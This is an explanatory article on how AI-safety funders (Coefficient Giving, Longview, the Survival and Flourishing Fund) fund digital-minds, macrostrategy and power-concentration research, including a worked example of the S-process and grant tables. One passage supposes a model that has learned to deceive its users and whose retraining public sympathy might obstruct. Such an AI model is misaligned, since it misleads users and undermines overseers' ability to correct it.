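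Both Coefficient Giving and Longview had evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors. GreaterWrong (2025), a mirror of the EA Forum, dates *Forethought has room for more funding* to 21 November 2025. In the comments, a reader asked why Coefficient Giving had not filled the gap with money from Good Ventures. The reply was that Coefficient Giving was still keen to recommend Forethought, but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that it was not a good fit for the foundation's "specific preferences at the moment". Forethought could not say what those preferences were. Seven weeks earlier, Berger had said that Good Ventures would consider macrostrategy.

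Forethought had raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions in the previous 12 months, according to *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, its appeal on the funding platform Manifund. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who gives out grants through Manifund, supported the appeal. He wrote that Coefficient Giving could not fund Forethought directly, for reasons he did not consider particularly important. Forethought was not in immediate financial trouble, and he saw his grant as making faster growth more comfortable.

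A sceptical commenter on the same page asked what would show that Forethought's work was succeeding, arguing that papers, podcast audiences and influence within one research community do not prove that any danger has shrunk. The commenter's example was Forethought's paper on whether automating AI research could set off runaway progress. Estimates of one crucial quantity in the paper range from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold for runaway progress. Forethought itself describes donations to it as a "high variance bet" whose value is hard to calculate.

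These are fair reasons for a donor to hesitate. But they would count equally against Coefficient Giving's endorsement, so they cannot by themselves explain why the adviser and the foundation reached different conclusions. Coefficient Giving had also supported such research before. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it recommended about $349,000 for the Forethought Foundation, an earlier organisation that MacAskill also led, to promote academic work on global priorities.

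Coefficient Giving has lost much of its own capacity for this kind of thinking. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving staff on big-picture AI strategy, left in 2025, and Davidson now helps lead Forethought. Berger was sorry to lose them, but thought Forethought could provide "an excellent home" for such research, and said Coefficient Giving could support it elsewhere "in some cases". He also saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money, and was considering rebuilding an in-house research team in 2026 to help close it.

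### Plenty of money, too few grantmakers

Good Ventures could afford to fund Forethought. By one public estimate, Coefficient Giving directed about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the $3.9 million request was about 1% of that. The estimate covers 226 published grants and leaves out an unknown number of unpublished ones. Technical safety alone accounted for more than 200 grants that year, which suggests the published list is far from complete.

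A Coefficient Giving recruitment post from May forecast about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures in 2026, and additional money from dozens of other donors. In March, Berger had written that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time setting up new organisations that could use more money later.

Staff time is a separate limit that may matter even where Good Ventures has no objection. The May post said a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually stay unspent for another year. It had already closed one request for proposals to free up staff, and it extended its job application deadline because too few people had applied.

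This puts small grants at a disadvantage. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million a year averages $2.5 million a month. If that person spent a month on a grant the size of Mila's, it would have to do about ten times as much good per dollar as the grants they could have made instead. In practice the required ratio is lower, because few small grants take a month of work and the other grants are only delayed. But a research project on AI consciousness still has to do much more good per dollar than a large safety grant to justify the same amount of a grantmaker's time.

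Berger's own example is the best argument on the other side. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project of some students linked to Stanford. The project became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Berger picked this example because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the average small grant. But a grantmaker who looked only at the dollars moved that year would have missed one of the organisation's best decisions.

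Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five established organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving did not fund them. The post's author replied that organisations like these might be trying to reduce their dependence on Coefficient Giving, might have received a grant recently, or might be waiting for someone to review them. Some could also use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

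The same reply said the new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. Fields with few organisations, such as digital minds or space governance, need that kind of help. But the examples in the May post were mostly about safety: a scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor AI systems' reasoning or verify agreements, and more independent auditors. The one clear overlap with Forethought's agenda was the character of AI systems, which the reply listed among subjects needing a funding strategy.

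## Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund: money set aside for particular questions

While Good Ventures stayed out of digital minds, Longview Philanthropy hired a grantmaker to specialise in the subject. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview, a donor adviser, in 2018, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It advises wealthy people on which grants to make and also runs several funds, including one only for digital minds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside evaluators to compare applicants for money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has no separate fund for digital minds, but it reserves part of the budget for evaluators who care especially about freedom or fairness.

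### Longview's donors choose the cause

Longview Philanthropy advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, and argues that a dollar given to such a project can be worth several times as much as one from an existing donor. Good Ventures is by far the largest donor in the field, so this mostly means covering costs that Good Ventures does not.

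Longview Philanthropy runs private funds for large donors on frontier AI, digital minds and nuclear weapons policy. It sends reports on these funds only to their donors, which it says lets it back riskier or confidential projects. Its one public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. That money paid for six grants on AI policy and research, and Longview mentions no digital minds project among them.

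A donor who picks Longview's digital minds fund has already decided that the subject deserves money, so Longview's staff only have to compare digital minds projects with one another, not with AI safety projects. The size of the fund therefore reflects what donors want more than how Longview ranks the two causes.

### From the 2025 consortium to the 2026 call

In May 2025 Longview launched the Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. The Digital Minds Newsletter described it as the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, formerly called Polaris Ventures, whose AI funding goes to work on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Navigation Fund has since handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute, which separately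 plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on research into how brains produce conscious experience and intelligent behaviour.

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist, runs the programme at Longview. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025), he wrote that he had once seen little to do on the subject beyond philosophy of mind and perhaps some ethics. He now saw practical work to do, and he thought society might soon make decisions about AI systems that would be hard to undo. Nobody knew which projects would succeed, so he planned to try many kinds and see which worked.

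Longview's next call closed on 24 July 2026. Longview kept the same three tracks:

- **Grants for applied work**, typically $50,000 to $2 million at first, for new organisations, new programmes or single projects.
- **Research fellowships** of one or two years, at $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Fellows paid through a university get at most $120,000, plus benefits and a research budget worth 10% of their salary. Those paid directly get at least $80,000, out of which they cover their own insurance and travel.
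- **Career development fellowships** of a few months to a year, for people moving into the field. The stipend depends on their experience and where they live.

Freitas-Groff said in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) that much of the call was unchanged, but that he was relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI that has moral status or seems to. The rules for applicants changed to match. In 2025 the research fellowships were mainly for people with technical training, although Longview would consider exceptional lawyers and social scientists. In 2026 Longview treated backgrounds in law, medicine and applied social science the same as computer science.

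In 2025, governance was already one of five areas of interest, and Longview and its partners suggested that applicants might study economic or political rights for AI. The 2026 suggestions omit those rights and add outside auditors, duties to uphold the law, and the risk of gradual disempowerment. The newer list focuses more on protecting people, but both lists are only illustrations, so the change may not mean much.

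On the technical side, Freitas-Groff thinks researchers have paid too little attention to what would make an experience good or bad for an AI system, compared with whether it has experiences at all. Longview also wants research on measures such as the feature that lets Anthropic's models end a conversation, including whether such measures create new risks. It is less likely to fund philosophy of mind that has no bearing on practical decisions.

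Web searches turn up no list of awards from either call.

### Sympathy for AI and the risk of takeover

Like 80,000 Hours, Longview worries about mistakes in both directions. In its 2026 call, it warns that people might deny future evidence about what goes on inside AI systems, or feel "overzealous sympathy" that blocks steps to reduce risk. For example, if voters believed that retraining a model was like killing someone, a company might find it harder to retrain one that had learned to deceive its users.

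Longview's ideal applicant understands how digital minds and catastrophic AI risk affect each other. Longview asked for almost the same thing in 2025, but the warning about sympathy is new, and the purpose of the communications work has changed. In 2025 the funders wanted to help digital sentience organisations get their ideas across to decision makers and the public. A year later Longview wanted to keep the public discussion thoughtful and responsive to experts.

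These conditions keep the work from undermining AI safety, but they don't make safety its main purpose. A commenter on the EA Forum endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but declined to endorse its digital minds fund, though he held this view weakly. He thought a funder should work back to what to fund now from one of two goals, preventing AI takeover or making the long-term future go well if there is no takeover. He expected the digital minds fund to support a mixture of studies and "unfocused field-building" instead.

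Freitas-Groff replied that his goal was the second one, as long as the work had a fairly direct connection to the wellbeing of AI systems. He also cared about preventing takeover, but gave it less weight. The digital minds fund therefore puts shaping the future ahead of reducing AI risk, and his reply is about as clear a statement of priorities as any of these funders has made.

They still disagreed about how to reach that goal. The commenter feared that recruits would spend their careers on whether today's chatbots are conscious and never reach the question of what kinds of minds will eventually fill the universe. Someone else replied that society will settle that question politically, and that the best preparation is a group of researchers with a good reputation, sensible early norms and the trust of the people who will make the decisions. The commenter conceded that he did not know what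 anyone should do now.

The case for building a field first seems stronger, since the critic had no better project to suggest. But somebody could check his prediction about recruits in a few years by looking at what they work on, though outsiders will struggle to do so while the fund's reports stay private.

### How much of Longview's money goes to digital minds

Longview does not publish what it spends on digital minds, so outsiders cannot work out the share. The *Bulletin* lists Longview as directing over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Some of that may be for other causes. Late in 2025, Longview put its own total at over $50 million, including its nuclear programme.

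The *Bulletin*'s 2026 figure of $350 million is an extrapolation. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the *Bulletin* doubled that $177 million increase to cover the full year. The estimate could be much too high if a few very large gifts in the spring caused most of the increase.

Ten grants at the top of Longview's published typical range would cost $20 million, or about 6% of $350 million. Longview could easily spend much less, since the field's main bottleneck, according to the same call, is the small number of people in it.

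Macroscopic Ventures does not seem to publish a breakdown either. The *Bulletin* estimates that Macroscopic gave $30 million in 2025 and says the funder plans to give $100 million in 2026. About $10 million is for a joint call with another funder on the role of countries other than the United States and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to be safe and widely beneficial if more democracies have a say in it. This argument overlaps with concern about concentrated power, although much of the call is about safety.

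### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the fund's 2026 application page describe these steps:

1. An organisation applies. Its application also counts as a request for a Speculation Grant, an early payment that one of a group of trusted people can approve. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
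2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, read the applications. For each one they estimate how much good a further dollar would do, and how quickly that falls as the applicant gets more.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
4. Tallinn gives similar numbers for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
5. Software combines the two sets of numbers to work out who gets what, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

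A simplified, invented example shows why the method matters for unusual subjects. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 to divide between a lab that studies AI consciousness and a group that audits AI models for hidden loyalties. The numbers are their separate estimates of how much good each $100,000 would do.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the consciousness lab | 10 | 6 | 2 |
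| Ana on the auditors | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben on the consciousness lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the auditors | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Donor on letting Ana decide | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Donor on letting Ben decide | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The donor most wants Ana to direct the first $100,000, and she gives it to the lab. The donor values Ben's first turn at 8 and Ana's second at 7, so Ben goes next and gives $100,000 to the auditors. Ana then directs the last $100,000. She values giving it to the lab at 6 and to the auditors at no more than 5, so she gives it to the lab, which ends up with $200,000, while the auditors have $100,000.

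If the two had averaged their scores, the result would have been reversed. The auditors' first $100,000 would have scored 6.5, the lab's first 5, the auditors' second 3.5 and the lab's second 3. The lab would have received half as much because Ben had no interest in it.

The fund designed the S-process to have this effect, favouring projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone mildly likes. In 2025 it added a simulated evaluator that held the average of everyone's views, but this accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended. An unusual subject can therefore get funded if just one evaluator is enthusiastic about it and Tallinn trusts that person with enough money.

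### Tallinn's priorities and the two tracks about power

Tallinn's list of priorities is mostly about restraining AI. The *Bulletin* summarises it as certification for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling rules, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to support good uses of AI, including healthcare, help for human intelligence and "positive moralities". The summary does not mention digital minds or space. Evaluators may fund work outside his priorities and sometimes do, according to a copy of the fund's website on the grants directory Granted AI.

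The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives power concentration a more definite place. Since 2024 it has run two special tracks alongside its main one, each with its own evaluators. The Freedom Track covers how to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or elsewhere, and the Fairness Track covers how AI can help people who have little power. According to the fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), the tracks are separate because people in the United States and elsewhere tend to treat one value as left-wing and the other as right-wing, so a panel that seeks consensus may neglect both. The fund also warns that AI makes it much easier to exercise authority over others.

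The tracks' stated aims fit power concentration well, but their totals are a poor measure of what the fund spends on it. In 2025 the three Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, against a planned $2–4 million, while the three Fairness Track evaluators recommended only $1.8 million. The largest Freedom Track recommendations were $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and $1 million for PIBBSS, a research group that works mainly on AI safety. The fund says that evaluators crossed between tracks so much that the distinction lost some of its meaning.

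Applicants could flag their work as relevant to either value, and those who did received about 45% of the money. That share is no better as a measure, because applicants who flag their work get extra attention from evaluators and risk nothing.

### What the 2025 round paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, including early grants that exceeded the final recommendations. It describes nearly all the grants as "general support", so any count of future-shaping work has to rely on what each recipient mostly does.

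A narrow count covers only organisations that study digital minds, the moral treatment of non-human beings by AI, or macrostrategy. A broader count adds groups that work on suffering risks, gradual disempowerment, democratic control of AI, or how institutions and AI systems should reflect human values.

| Recipient | Main subject | Amount | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, Worldview Investigation Team | Comparing causes, AI consciousness | $166,000 | Narrow |
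| Forethought | Macrostrategy, AI-enabled coups | $103,000 | Narrow |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | AI that considers non-human beings | $83,000 | Narrow |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Macrostrategy | $80,000 | Narrow |
| Alignment in Complex Systems | Gradual disempowerment, AI alignment | $706,000 | Broad |
| Effective Institutions Project | Decisions in powerful institutions | $378,000 | Broad |
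| Center on Long-Term Risk | Suffering risks, conflict between AI systems | $200,000 | Broad |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Democratic control of AI | $195,000 | Broad |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Human values in AI and institutions | $149,000 | Broad |
| Plurality Institute | Technology for cooperation | $100,000 | Broad |

The narrow count comes to $432,000, or 1.2% of the round, and the broader one to $2.16 million, or 6.2%. Adding the forecasting groups Metaculus and Sage Future, since Forethought's agenda also includes AI tools for forecasting, would raise the share to about 9%. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop and is best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, received $2.04 million.

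About a third of the money in the broader count is conditional. The fund offered $727,000 of it as matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The Effective Institutions Project chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise $1.43 million to collect its full pledge of $358,000.

These shares are better evidence about priorities than Longview's totals would be, because every applicant competed for the same money. They still depend on who applied, how much they asked for and which 12 people evaluated the applications. Forethought had no strong enthusiast among the S-process evaluators. Its grant covered only about 2.5% of its 2026 budget, and no recommendation from any track exceeded $66,000.

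The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how a larger budget would have been distributed, by continuing the simulation past the point where Tallinn's money ran out. Forethought would have received $80,000 of an extra $5 million, or 1.6%, compared with 0.3% of the money recommended in the actual round. The evaluators apparently thought Forethought could use more money well, but ranked it behind many other uses. SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, would have received $780,000 of the same $5 million.

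### The 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026. Half was for the main track, with $2–4 million for each of the Freedom and Fairness tracks and each of three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement. The final figure may well be higher. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025) and later results show that every round from the second half of 2022 to 2025 gave away more than the top of its estimated range.

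Two of the new rounds aim partly to shape the future, though none is about digital minds or space. The organisers of the animal welfare round argue that how people treat animals now may influence how AI systems later treat all sentient beings. The organisers of the self-enhancement round hope that people with greater intelligence could keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it.

The fund expected to announce its main results in September 2026 and the others by the end of November. Web searches in early December found no announcement of any of them.

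Tallinn is also paying for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same method. Oliver Habryka announced it in 2026, with a budget of about $20 million and plans for four rounds a year. Dustin Moskovitz is another of its first donors, which is a notable change because he once decided against letting an independent body choose his grants. If one of the evaluators is enthusiastic about digital minds, some of Moskovitz's money could reach that field without any decision by Good Ventures.

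Neither Longview nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund has set aside money for space governance yet. The Fund's published 2025 recommendations include no organisation that works mainly on space, and web searches turn up no space governance grant from Longview. The closest is the Fund's general support for Forethought, which planned to spend part of its time studying the subject.
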